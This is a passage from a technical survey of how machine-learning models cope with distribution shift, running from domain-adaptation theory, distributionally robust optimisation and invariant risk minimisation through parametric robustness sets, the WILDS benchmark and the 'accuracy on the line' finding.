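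Some methods try to reduce the distance by learning image features that have the same distribution at both hospitals. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* shows by counterexample that such features and a low error on the training distribution do not guarantee success on the target. If half the patients at each hospital are ill, for example, the features could match A's ill patients with B's healthy ones, and A's healthy patients with B's ill ones. The distance between the two hospitals' features would be zero, but every prediction that was right at A would be wrong for the matching patients at B.

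### Impossibility theorems

A better algorithm would still need assumptions of this kind. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) study algorithms that receive labelled data from P but only unlabelled data from Q. They examine three assumptions: the input distributions are close in the class-based distance, λ is small, and covariate shift holds. They prove that no such algorithm is guaranteed to succeed when covariate shift is combined with only one of the other two assumptions.

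A version of their simplest example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 1,999 as inputs. P is uniform over the odd numbers, all with label 0, and Q is uniform over the even numbers, all with label 1. H contains the rules that assign 1 to every number below some cut-off and 0 to the rest. Covariate shift holds, because one fixed labelling rule covers both distributions. The input distributions are also very close, with ½ d only 0.001, because any two rules in H disagree on an unbroken run of numbers, which contains almost equally many odd and even ones. Yet the rule that labels everything 0 is perfect on P and always wrong on Q. The lowest combined error on P and Q for any rule in H is λ = 0.999, so the bound for the all-0 rule is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, which equals its error on Q.

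No hospital's patients alternate like this, and assuming that similar inputs have similar labels would exclude the example, but a developer would have to defend that assumption. The problem remains hard even under some quite strong assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner assume a close relationship between P and Q and a small class of models that contains a perfect one for Q, yet the amount of data needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of this data can be unlabelled examples from Q, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

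The 2010 theorems are also a reason not to rely on importance weighting. They describe pairs of tasks where weighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it far worse on the other. The algorithm cannot tell which task it faces, because the data it receives looks identical for both.

### Choosing the radius

DRO's guarantee covers hospital B only if B lies within the radius r, which someone has to choose. Ren and colleagues call their version "a parameter chosen by the user". Hu and colleagues suggest adjusting it until the user is content with the balance between average error and variation across groups. Developers can estimate both quantities from the training data, but neither measures how far the next hospital's data will be from the training data.

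The radius has no natural unit. When the share of over-80s rises from 20% to 40%, the Pearson divergence is 0.25 but the KL divergence is about 0.10. A Wasserstein distance depends on how the images are stored, since rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 divides it by 255. The class-based distance depends on the model class, because a richer class contains more pairs of models that might disagree. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) propose another scale, on which a shift's intensity is the fraction of Q's range of possible inputs that lies outside P's range. The change in age has intensity zero on this scale, since no new kind of patient appears.

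Friedman and Chowers acknowledge that the exact intensity is usually impossible to calculate, so they instead use the average distance from each shifted image to its nearest training image. On images they made with a generative model, the accuracy of many classifiers fell roughly linearly as this distance grew. Distance can therefore be informative within one family of shifts, but two different kinds of shift at the same distance may not be equally harmful.

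Much of the theory sets the radius to protect against chance variation in the sample, such as which patients happened to be included. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees need the radius to shrink towards zero as the sample grows. One common rate is 1/√n, which is about 0.0045 for 50,000 X-rays, up to a constant factor. A radius that shrinks this way does not protect against a move to hospital B, because collecting more X-rays at hospital A does not bring the two hospitals' distributions any closer.

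### Robustness against conservatism

Li and colleagues instead study a radius that stays fixed, using the Wasserstein distance. They bound the excess loss on Q, meaning the loss above the lowest that any available decision could achieve there. Two terms in the bound depend on r:

- The first is the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the set, multiplied by L, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. It falls as r grows, and reaches zero once the set contains Q.
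- The second is a penalty for caution. It is the amount by which the loss of the best decision for P could rise anywhere in the set, and it grows with r.

Once the set contains Q, enlarging it can loosen the bound but never tighten it. The bound's other terms are sampling error and the difference between the lowest achievable losses on P and Q. The bound assumes that the loss changes gradually with the data, so it does not apply directly to right-or-wrong loss, which jumps from 0 to 1.

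This makes the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't prove that DRO beats ordinary training. In Li and colleagues' worked example, DRO with a radius below 1 makes the same decision as ERM, and its bound is never lower than ERM's. More generally, if data is unlimited and r is exactly the distance from P to Q, then Q is in the set. The penalty therefore already covers the most that ERM's decision could lose when the distribution shifts from P to Q, so ERM satisfies the same bound.

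Li and colleagues' evidence for a benefit comes from simulations. In one, a shop orders two products before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. An unrestricted Wasserstein set would make no difference here, because the worst case adds the same amount to the expected cost of every order. Li and colleagues therefore allowed only the average demand to shift. When they gave DRO the correct size of the shift but not its direction, its orders tended to cost less than ERM's, and the advantage grew with the size of the shift. But DRO ordered more of the second product, so it could do worse than ERM when demand rose mainly for the first. As in Hu and colleagues' work, DRO became useful only after the researchers restricted the form of the shift.

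A second simulation shows that too much caution can be expensive. Ten stores stock up before an increase in demand and can buy emergency supplies later at 30 per unit. When the assumed increase was too small, DRO generally did better than ERM. When it was too large and early stock cost only 5 per unit, DRO bought so much in advance that its total cost was well above ERM's.

Li and colleagues also study robust satisficing, which replaces the radius with a target level of expected loss. It chooses the decision whose loss above this target grows most slowly with distance from the training data. A hospital could probably interpret a target error rate more easily than a Wasserstein radius. In the shop simulation, robust satisficing could beat DRO when the direction of the shift was known and its size was badly underestimated, but it did worse overall than ERM when only the size was known.

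They note that training data alone gives no principled way to set either parameter. Setting them requires knowing roughly how large the shift will be or in which direction it will go. For the pneumonia model, that might mean comparing records from several other hospitals. The comparison could also show what differs between hospitals, such as the scanner or the rule for ordering X-rays. A parametric robustness set directly limits changes of that kind.

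## Defining shift by what changed in the process that made the data

Several steps produce a medical record. A patient falls ill or stays healthy, a doctor decides whether to order a test, and the laboratory returns a result. On the causal view of distribution shift, each step is a mechanism, and Q differs from P because some mechanisms changed while the rest stayed the same. The unchanged mechanisms connect P and Q. Researchers often also assume that few mechanisms change at once, which *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) calls "sparse causal mechanism shifts".

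### Mechanisms and interventions

Let A be a patient's age, Y the disease (1 if ill), O whether a doctor ordered the test (1 if so), and L the result. Their joint distribution splits into four factors:

P(A, Y, O, L) = P(A) P(Y | A) P(O | A, Y) P(L | A, Y, O).

Algebraically, this factorization holds for any four variables in any order. It becomes a causal claim if each factor describes how its variable arises from that variable's direct causes. The third factor, for example, then means that age and disease influence whether a doctor orders a test. Doctors can't see Y, but ill patients have symptoms that prompt an order. A causal graph represents such claims with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

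An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. If hospital B's doctors order tests more freely than hospital A's, the intervention replaces P(O | A, Y). A budget cut or a new guideline that changes how freely doctors order tests also counts as an intervention, even if nobody ran an experiment.

A model that predicts the disease from the other three variables takes X = (A, O, L) as input. When the testing policy changes, P(X | Y) changes because orders are part of the input. P(Y | X) also changes, because an order is weaker evidence of illness where doctors test almost everyone. The shift is therefore neither covariate shift nor label shift, although only one step of the process changed. Those definitions treat the input as a single block, so they cannot represent a change in only one part of it.

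### Predictors that hold in every environment

If the mechanism that produces Y is the same everywhere, so is the distribution of Y given its direct causes, whatever happens to the other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this fact in reverse, to find the causes. Their method needs data from several environments, such as several hospitals:

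1. Take a subset of the input variables.
2. Test whether the relation between Y and that subset is the same in every environment. In the linear case, this means the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
3. Repeat for every subset, and keep those that the test does not reject.
4. Report only the variables that appear in all the subsets kept.

The true set of direct causes will very probably pass the test, so any variable in the final list is very probably a direct cause. The researchers don't need to know the graph or which variables changed between environments. If the environments are alike, so many subsets pass that the final list may be empty, which is the right result because the causes can't be identified from such data.

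One of their examples comes from experiments in which biologists disabled individual genes. The activity of gene YMR321C varied more in the altered cells than in the untreated ones, so the empty subset fails the test. Once the analysis takes the activity of gene YPL273W into account, the difference is no longer significant, and the subset containing that gene passes.

The guarantee requires that nothing intervened on Y itself, and the main version also requires that no hidden factor influences both Y and its causes. The 1997 change in the criteria for diabetes violates the first condition because it changed how the label was assigned.

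An invariant predictor also solves a problem in distributionally robust optimisation. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the uncertainty set allows any change to the inputs' distribution, however large, but leaves the mechanism for Y alone, then under squared loss the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk is the average of Y given its direct causes. A developer who insists on invariance is therefore preparing for changes of unlimited size, which makes the resulting model cautious.

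### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every subset is impractical with many variables, since each extra variable doubles the number of subsets. With images it is also the wrong search, because pixels don't cause a diagnosis one by one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose instead to learn features Φ(X) on which one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every training environment. Writing Pₑ for the distribution of environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is

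min over Φ and w of Σₑ R(w∘Φ; Pₑ), subject to w being optimal on top of Φ in each environment e.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the synthetic example with a cause C, an outcome Y and a by-product S, where only the slope of Y on C is the same in every environment. Given C and S and a noise variance of 10, ordinary regression puts a coefficient of 0.91 on S and only 0.09 on C, because S tracks Y with less noise. In an environment that set S to a million, the regression's error would be enormous. Minimising the worst error over the training environments would not help, since they show that this amounts to training on a weighted mix of those environments, and using S reduces the error on every such mix. Requiring the same predictor to be optimal in every environment rules out using S.

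The constraint is hard to optimise, so they replace it with a penalty. In this practical version, called IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is just a number that multiplies it:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ R(Φ; Pₑ) + γ × (slope of R(w·Φ; Pₑ) in w at w = 1)² ].

If scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss with respect to that scaling isn't zero there, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by γ.

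"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits labelled low (0–4) or high (5–9). The experiment flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. It also coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Colour is a spurious correlation here, a pattern that predicts the label in training but stops predicting it, or reverses, elsewhere. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 75% maximum possible without using colour.

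Their guarantee for new environments is much narrower than this result suggests. It covers only linear models, leaving the nonlinear case open, and it requires sufficiently diverse environments, whose number may have to grow with the number of parameters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) then showed that, in its linear setting, IRM succeeds if there are more training environments than features whose link to the label varies. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses only those unstable features can have a lower risk than the best invariant one. In the nonlinear case, IRM fails unless the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, so it behaves much like ordinary training.

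*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a separate flaw in the penalty by reducing the coloured digits to two signals, X₁ (shape) and X₂ (colour). The label Y is +1 or −1. X₁ agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment, while X₂ agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. With an unrestricted w, IRM produces a predictor that uses only X₁. When w can only scale the output, IRM produces a predictor that also uses X₂. Its output has the sign of X₁ and a magnitude of about 0.96 when the signals agree and 0.29 when they don't.

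No scaling of those outputs would reduce the squared loss in either environment, so the penalty is zero. But the predictor depends on X₂ more than an ordinarily trained one does. In a test environment where X₂ agrees with Y only 10% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for unrestricted IRM. This failure occurs even with unlimited data, and Kamath and colleagues prove that it can persist with infinitely many training environments. Finite samples add another problem, because a truly invariant predictor may not look invariant in them.

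*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) also reports that, on digits coloured by a different scheme, the original IRM code did no better than ordinary training under either of two ways of dividing the data into environments. A model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly, but removing the colour by hand requires knowing in advance that colour will change.

Arjovsky and colleagues think ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding when people label images by looking at them. They see more promise for invariance when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy of the patient who was X-rayed.

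### A change in testing policy

One can also name the mechanism that may change and limit how far it moves. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, do this for a model that is already trained, to find out how badly it could perform. The laboratory-testing example is theirs. They describe the testing rate by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and write σ for the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. If η(A, Y) is the log-odds of an order at hospital A, the shifted policy is

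P_δ(O = 1 | A, Y) = σ(η(A, Y) + s), where s = δ₀ for healthy patients and δ₁ for ill ones.

Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a testing rate of 50% to about 73%, and a rate of 90% to about 96%. The rate stays between 0 and 100% for any value of δ. The other three factors do not change.

In their simulation, which leaves out age, half the patients are ill, and doctors order the test for 73% of ill patients and 27% of healthy ones. A patient with an order therefore has a 73% chance of being ill, and a patient without one has a 27% chance. Setting δ₀ = δ₁ = 1 raises the testing rates to 88% for ill patients and 50% for healthy ones, which lowers the chance of illness to 64% with an order and 19% without. A model that learned the old chances is then wrong for patients with and without an order, although neither the disease nor the laboratory has changed.

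The developers can estimate the risk under such a policy from hospital A's records alone, by importance weighting. Only the factor for testing differs, so the weight P_δ/P is

w(O, A, Y) = exp(s·O) × (1 + exp(η)) / (1 + exp(η + s)).

For a tested patient, the weight is the new testing rate divided by the old one. For an untested patient, it is the new rate of not testing divided by the old one. With δ₀ = δ₁ = 1, a healthy patient who had the test gets a weight of 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86, and an ill patient who did not gets 0.12/0.27, or about 0.44. The risk under the new policy is the weighted average loss, E[w ℓ], over patients from P. Unlike the weights for covariate shift, these depend on the label, which is available because hospital A's records include the diagnoses.

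The worst-case loss is the highest value of this average over all δ whose length, √(δ₀² + δ₁²), is at most some bound. Searching for it directly is hard in general, and the estimates become noisy when the weights are large. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function of δ. For a single change that applies to all patients alike, this is

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + aδ + ½bδ².

The coefficient a is the average covariance between loss and testing among patients of the same age and disease status. If the model does worse on tested patients than on otherwise similar untested ones, a is positive, and slightly more testing will raise the loss. Developers can estimate both coefficients from the original data without weights. The approximation is good for small shifts but can fail for large ones.

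They also tried the method on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic faces, with 31 parameters for changes in attributes such as baldness and lipstick. With the length of δ limited to 2, the worst shifts they found reduced average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. In a typical case, the largest parameter change raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, which suggests that the classifier relied on hair. A direct search using weights found milder shifts and underestimated accuracy under them, predicting 82.1% when it was actually 88.9%.

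### Why the change needs a limit

Without a bound on δ, the worst case in the laboratory example is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no ill ones. The definition allows this policy because it changes only P(O | A, Y), but no real hospital would adopt it. In the simulation, a crude model that predicts illness whenever there is an order has an error rate of 27% at hospital A, 31% after the log-odds of an order rise by 1 for everyone, and 100% in the unrestricted worst case.

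Limiting the shift by the size of a subpopulation does not exclude this policy either. Suppose Q may keep any 20% of the healthy patients and any 20% of the ill ones. 27% of the healthy patients had the test and 27% of the ill ones did not, so the worst Q can consist entirely of those two groups. Thams and colleagues warn that an f-divergence set around the whole joint distribution may also be too conservative.

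An invariant model avoids the danger but can lose a lot of accuracy. To be safe under any testing policy, it could ignore orders and results and predict from age alone. The simulation has no ages, so the model would have to guess at random, with an error of 50%. The crude model has a lower error at every hospital where doctors test ill patients more often than healthy ones, which is presumably nearly all of them. The invariant model therefore gives up useful information to guard against testing policies that presumably few, if any, hospitals have.

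Users still have to choose the bound. In the simulation, δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = −1 would bring both testing rates to 50%, so a test order would give no information about whether a patient is ill. Whether a set should include that policy is a medical question, which a hospital can discuss because each δ translates into testing rates. Thams and colleagues suggest that users look at the worst case and, if that case is implausible, tighten the set, for example by limiting how differently the policy may change for ill and healthy patients.

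Singh and colleagues had earlier combined the two kinds of restriction in a training method. Their uncertainty set allows only named variables to shift and bounds the divergence between the old and new distributions of those variables. To make the optimisation tractable, they assume the shifting variables have no causes within the graph. Their method can therefore handle a limited change in the age distribution, but not a change in testing policy, because testing depends on age and disease.

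### Attributes behind the images

The laboratory example has four recorded variables, whereas an X-ray has thousands of pixels. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, deal with images by describing each one through a list of attributes, of which the label is one. For a mammogram, the label might be cancer or benign, and another attribute might be the hospital. They factorise the data as

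P(attributes, image) = P(attributes) P(image | attributes),

and assume that a shift changes only the first factor. If the label is the only attribute, this is label shift. Adding the hospital as an attribute also allows the link between hospital and diagnosis to change. They study three shifts:

- Spurious correlation: two attributes go together in training but not in testing, as when most of the cancers come from one hospital.
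- Low-data drift: some values of an attribute are much rarer in training than in testing.
- Unseen data shift: some values never occur in training, although the training data contains at least two others.

With one label and one other attribute, combinations of these can describe any change in how often each pair of values occurs. But a hospital absent from training violates the support condition, so the fixed second factor is little direct help. The model must instead have learned from the hospitals it did see to ignore differences between hospitals.

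Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. Several methods beat ordinary training, but none was best in every case. CycleGAN, a network that generates extra training images by changing one attribute and keeping the others, was the most consistent method under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large image collection, did best under low-data drift and was among the best under unseen data shift. However, it was not the best choice on either of the two real-world datasets, one of cell images from several hospitals and the other of animal photographs from camera traps. Methods designed to learn features that don't depend on the environment, including IRM, brought limited gains and were rarely much better than simple alterations of the training images.

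Small details of the task changed the outcome. Randomly varying the colours was essential on two synthetic datasets but hurt performance on the cell images. In a dataset of simple coloured shapes, every method was perfect when the label was colour and some shapes were missing from training. Not every method was perfect when the label was shape and some colours were missing, though both cases are unseen data shift.

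These results may overstate how well the methods work. Wiles and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation data that matched the test distribution. For unseen shifts on the two real-world datasets, they used a separate out-of-distribution set instead. Hospital A's developers usually have neither kind of data. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the best method can't be chosen in advance from the dataset alone, and they recommend focusing on cases where something is known about the shift.

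### When nobody knows the graph

Causal definitions are hard to apply because developers seldom know the causal graph. Methods for learning the graph from data don't fully solve this. The *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that analysts find it hard to check such a method's output on the problem at hand, so they can't tell whether to trust it.

The objection is weaker against Thams and colleagues' approach, which doesn't require the whole graph. To study a change in testing policy, developers must know and have records of what influences a doctor's decision to order a test, but they don't need to know what causes the disease or how the laboratory result arises.

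Thams and colleagues also reply that their calculations work for factorisations that aren't causal. Developers who didn't know that age affects testing could write

P(Y) P(O | Y) P(L, A | O, Y)

and shift only P(O | Y). The worst-case loss over this set is still something they can estimate. The drawback is that the set now holds the ages of tested and untested patients fixed, so more testing changes the ages of the patients as a whole. Suppose that 80% of tested ill patients and 40% of untested ones are over 60. Raising the testing rate among the ill from 50% to 73% would then raise the share of ill patients over 60 from 60% to 69%. A new testing policy can't make patients older. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that such a shift has no interpretation as a plausible change in the real process.

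The reply therefore preserves the calculation but gives up much of the realism that made a causal set preferable to a distance. It also doesn't help with mechanisms that nobody measured. Their method can model changes in how often recorded attributes occur together, but it doesn't immediately extend to a new scanner that makes the same patient's X-ray look different. They warn that if the chosen shifts omit an important real change, the worst-case loss may be too optimistic and give false confidence.

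## The case for measuring robustness on shared test sets

Under each of the definitions so far, developers must specify before testing which factor may change, how far the distribution may move, or which mechanism may vary. For many real shifts, nobody can do this well. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes tissue slides that differ between hospitals in patients, staining and imaging, and wildlife photographs that differ between cameras in lighting, colour, angle, background, vegetation and the mix of animals. No one has a formula for how all of these vary together, but researchers can collect slides from several hospitals and count a model's errors on them. On this view, the collected data defines the shift, and Q is whatever distribution the new hospital's slides come from.

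The main argument for this approach is that a sample from a real hospital also contains changes nobody listed, in the combinations in which they occur. These combinations can affect accuracy. In a set of satellite images that Koh and colleagues study, accuracy differs between world regions only on images from later years than the training data. A developer who tested a change of region and a change of year separately would have missed this difference.

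Collected data can also show that an assumption is wrong, and a model's error rate at a new hospital is informative even if nobody can explain it.

### How WILDS was built

WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets, with tasks that range from detecting tumours to completing computer code. Koh and colleagues chose the datasets with specialists in each field. They wanted splits between training and test data that reflect real uses, and on which standard models do substantially worse than they do in-distribution (ID). They also wanted each training set to cover several domains, with each example labelled by domain. A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera (called an environment in the work on invariance). They wanted several labelled domains because models "cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts", which is the lesson of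 the label-flipping argument.

Formally, they treat both distributions as mixtures of domains:

P = Σ p_d P_d and Q = Σ q_d P_d,

where P_d is the distribution of domain d, and p_d and q_d are its shares of the training and test data. They distinguish two kinds of shift:

- In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the shares differ. The usual score is the model's result on its worst domain. This is close to the set of named groups in DRO.
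- In domain generalisation, the test domains don't occur in training at all. The usual score is the average result on the new domains.

Some of the ten datasets combine the two. The satellite images, for example, come from new years but from the same regions.

The Camelyon17-WILDS dataset resembles the pneumonia example. It contains 455,954 patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to predict whether a patch contains tumour. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals (ID) and 70.3% on patches from a hospital not used in training (OOD). Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

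The shift may not explain the whole gap of 22.9 percentage points, because the new hospital's patches could be harder to classify. To rule this out, Koh and colleagues prefer to test two models on the same data, where only one has trained on some data from the test domains. They did this with models that find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Accuracy was 63.3% for the model trained on some data from the test domains and 49.6% for the other. Harder photographs can't explain this difference, because both models were tested on the same ones.

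They also tried three methods designed for shift: IRM, a group version of DRO, and CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the learned features. On the tissue patches these scored 64.2%, 68.4% and 59.5%, all below ordinary training. The scores vary by several points between training runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but the methods generally failed to beat ordinary training on the other datasets too. (An earlier comparison called DomainBed had found much the same.)

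The exception was a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, where the domains are the demographic groups a comment mentions. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. This is the only one of the ten datasets with subpopulation shift alone, and the relevant groups are identified. Group DRO was designed for that situation, so the result gives some support to formal definitions when they fit the problem.

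WILDS can't show how often a change of domain does harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out several real shifts that made little difference, including changes of weather, time and location in object recognition in driving scenes. They also left out records of police stops in New York. Performance on these records differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce the disparities, so the shift was not the cause.

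### Hospitals as a random sample

A score from one new hospital is evidence about another only if something connects the two. The usual assumption is that domains are themselves random draws from a distribution over domains, Π. Nature or circumstance picks a hospital d from Π, and the hospital's patients then come from its own distribution P_d. If the training hospitals, the test hospitals and the future users are all independent draws from Π, a model's average risk at a new hospital is

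R̄(f) = E[R(f; P_d)], with d drawn from Π,

and the average over the test hospitals is an unbiased estimate of it. Koh and colleagues rely on a version of this assumption for the wildlife cameras and the code repositories. They split a large number of domains at random, and therefore treat the training and test domains as roughly interchangeable.

The assumption also determines the sample size. Suppose there are m test hospitals with n images each. Let b be the standard deviation of the model's error rate between hospitals, and w the typical standard deviation of its loss within one hospital. The variance of the estimate is then

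b²/m + w²/(mn).

Adding more images per hospital shrinks only the second term. Suppose the error rate averages 15% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between hospitals. Five hospitals with 10,000 images each give a standard error of about 4.5 points, and a hundred times as many images from the same five would leave it at about 4.5. Spreading the original 50,000 images evenly across fifty hospitals would cut it to about 1.4. For a claim about new hospitals, the sample size is therefore essentially the number of hospitals.

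A user may care more about how many hospitals will have serious trouble with a model than about its average performance. If the model does well at all five test hospitals, the share of hospitals where it does badly could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If it does well at all fifty of fifty test hospitals, the limit is about 6%.

By this standard, some well-known results rest on very little data. Camelyon17-WILDS has hundreds of thousands of patches but only one OOD test hospital. Its 70.3% may be a good estimate for that hospital, but it is a sample of one from Π, which is not enough to estimate b. Koh and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and warn developers not to overfit to such test sets. The wildlife dataset is much better, with 323 cameras, more than 200 of them in the training set. Subpopulation shift avoids the problem because the domains of interest are already in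 the data, so the number of examples in the smallest domain matters instead.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how the domains got into the sample. A random split of cameras justifies it for other cameras in the same network. Hospitals that share their data may not be typical of those that don't. Future years are not random draws from past ones. The satellite training images date from before 2013, and the test images date from 2016 or later.

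An investigator who collects data therefore still needs a premise connecting Q to P, but this premise is about how the hospitals were chosen rather than what can change. This is an advantage because the investigator can influence that choice, for example by recruiting hospitals at random from a national register, without understanding how their scanners differ.

### Effective robustness

Shared test sets also let researchers compare many models on the same data. The largest early comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. It describes 78 models with standard training, 86 with some intervention intended to improve robustness, and 30 trained on substantially more data, which together account for 194 of the 204.

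They call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Their natural test sets include ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. The synthetic ones use adversarial attacks and 38 kinds of corruption, such as blur and simulated fog.

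Accuracy on the shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness on its own, because better models tend to do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy on shifted data, but the shift costs it far more. They therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

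where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model with standard accuracy x. To find β, they convert the accuracies of the standard models to log-odds and fit a straight line.

Suppose, for illustration, that the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −log 2, so that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. An ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. The line predicts odds of 2 to 1 after the shift, or 66.7%, and suppose the model scores exactly that. An intervention then changes its standard accuracy to 75% and its shifted accuracy to 64%. At 75% the odds are 3 to 1, so the line predicts 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The new model's effective robustness is 64 − 60 = 4 percentage points.

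But the original model is still the better choice for shifted data, where it scores 66.7%. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data with the intervention minus the accuracy without it. Here it is −2.7 points. A useful intervention should be positive on both measures.

An extreme case shows why the second measure is necessary. If the original model guessed at random among 1,000 classes on half of the images, it would score about 40% on the standard test set and 33% on the shifted one. The line predicts 25% shifted accuracy for a model with 40% standard accuracy, so guessing would give the model about 8 points of effective robustness.

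### Which interventions helped

On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two test sets made from video frames, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well. The linear fits had r² values between 0.83 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. Most interventions left models close to the fitted line.

The main exception was training on more data, but the gains were small and inconsistent. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 percentage points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. One model trained on Google's collection of 300 million images had 1.1, because its accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had −0.23.

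Two of the tests measured whether a model stays correct across nearly identical video frames. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to fool it, gave average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on these tests, but average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy between frames than ordinary models but were less accurate under the shift.

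The result depends on the test set. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, several interventions did help. Combining two data augmentation techniques gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An adversarially trained model with a modified architecture achieved 22.7, along with a relative robustness of 5.7. The finding that interventions don't help on natural shifts therefore holds for most of the test sets of 2020, but not in general.

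### From synthetic to natural shifts

Synthetic shifts are easy to specify exactly, so it would be convenient if robustness to them predicted robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues report the correlations between these two kinds of robustness across models in their appendices.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
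|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness transferred weakly or not at all to the two collections of photographs and moderately to the video frames. It often failed to transfer even between synthetic shifts, since models trained on one corruption were mostly robust to that corruption alone.

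This is probably the best evidence for letting collected data define the shift. Researchers had specified changes precisely and made progress against them, but that progress predicted little about how models would perform on new photographs. This evidence doesn't show that every specification would fail. The corruptions and attacks describe changes to pixels, but a specification could instead describe changes in the patients or the testing policy. Taori and colleagues also say they don't want their results to discourage work on adversarial examples, which are a security problem whether or not they predict anything about natural shifts.

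### Accuracy on the line

The straight lines in these comparisons turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. They first applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale they found that

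Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset.

Across 1,060 models, the linear fit between accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and accuracy on a later reproduction of it had an R² of 0.997. The R² was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. On CIFAR-10, neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line. Longer training, different settings or more data from the same distribution moved a model along the line but not off it.

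Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies that were well below ID accuracies but almost exactly predictable from them. The theory of domain adaptation had not predicted this. A bound like that of Ben-David and colleagues limits how far OOD accuracy can be from ID accuracy, but allows any value within that limit.

They offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Let the label Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input be a point in d dimensions, normally distributed around Yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, whose length is 1, then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ, and add a push of size β in a random direction Δ:

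1. The new accuracy is Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ)/(γσ)).
2. If Δ is independent of the classifier, θ·Δ is only about 1/√d in size, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.
3. The probit of the new accuracy is therefore approximately α/γ times the probit of the old one, for every linear classifier.

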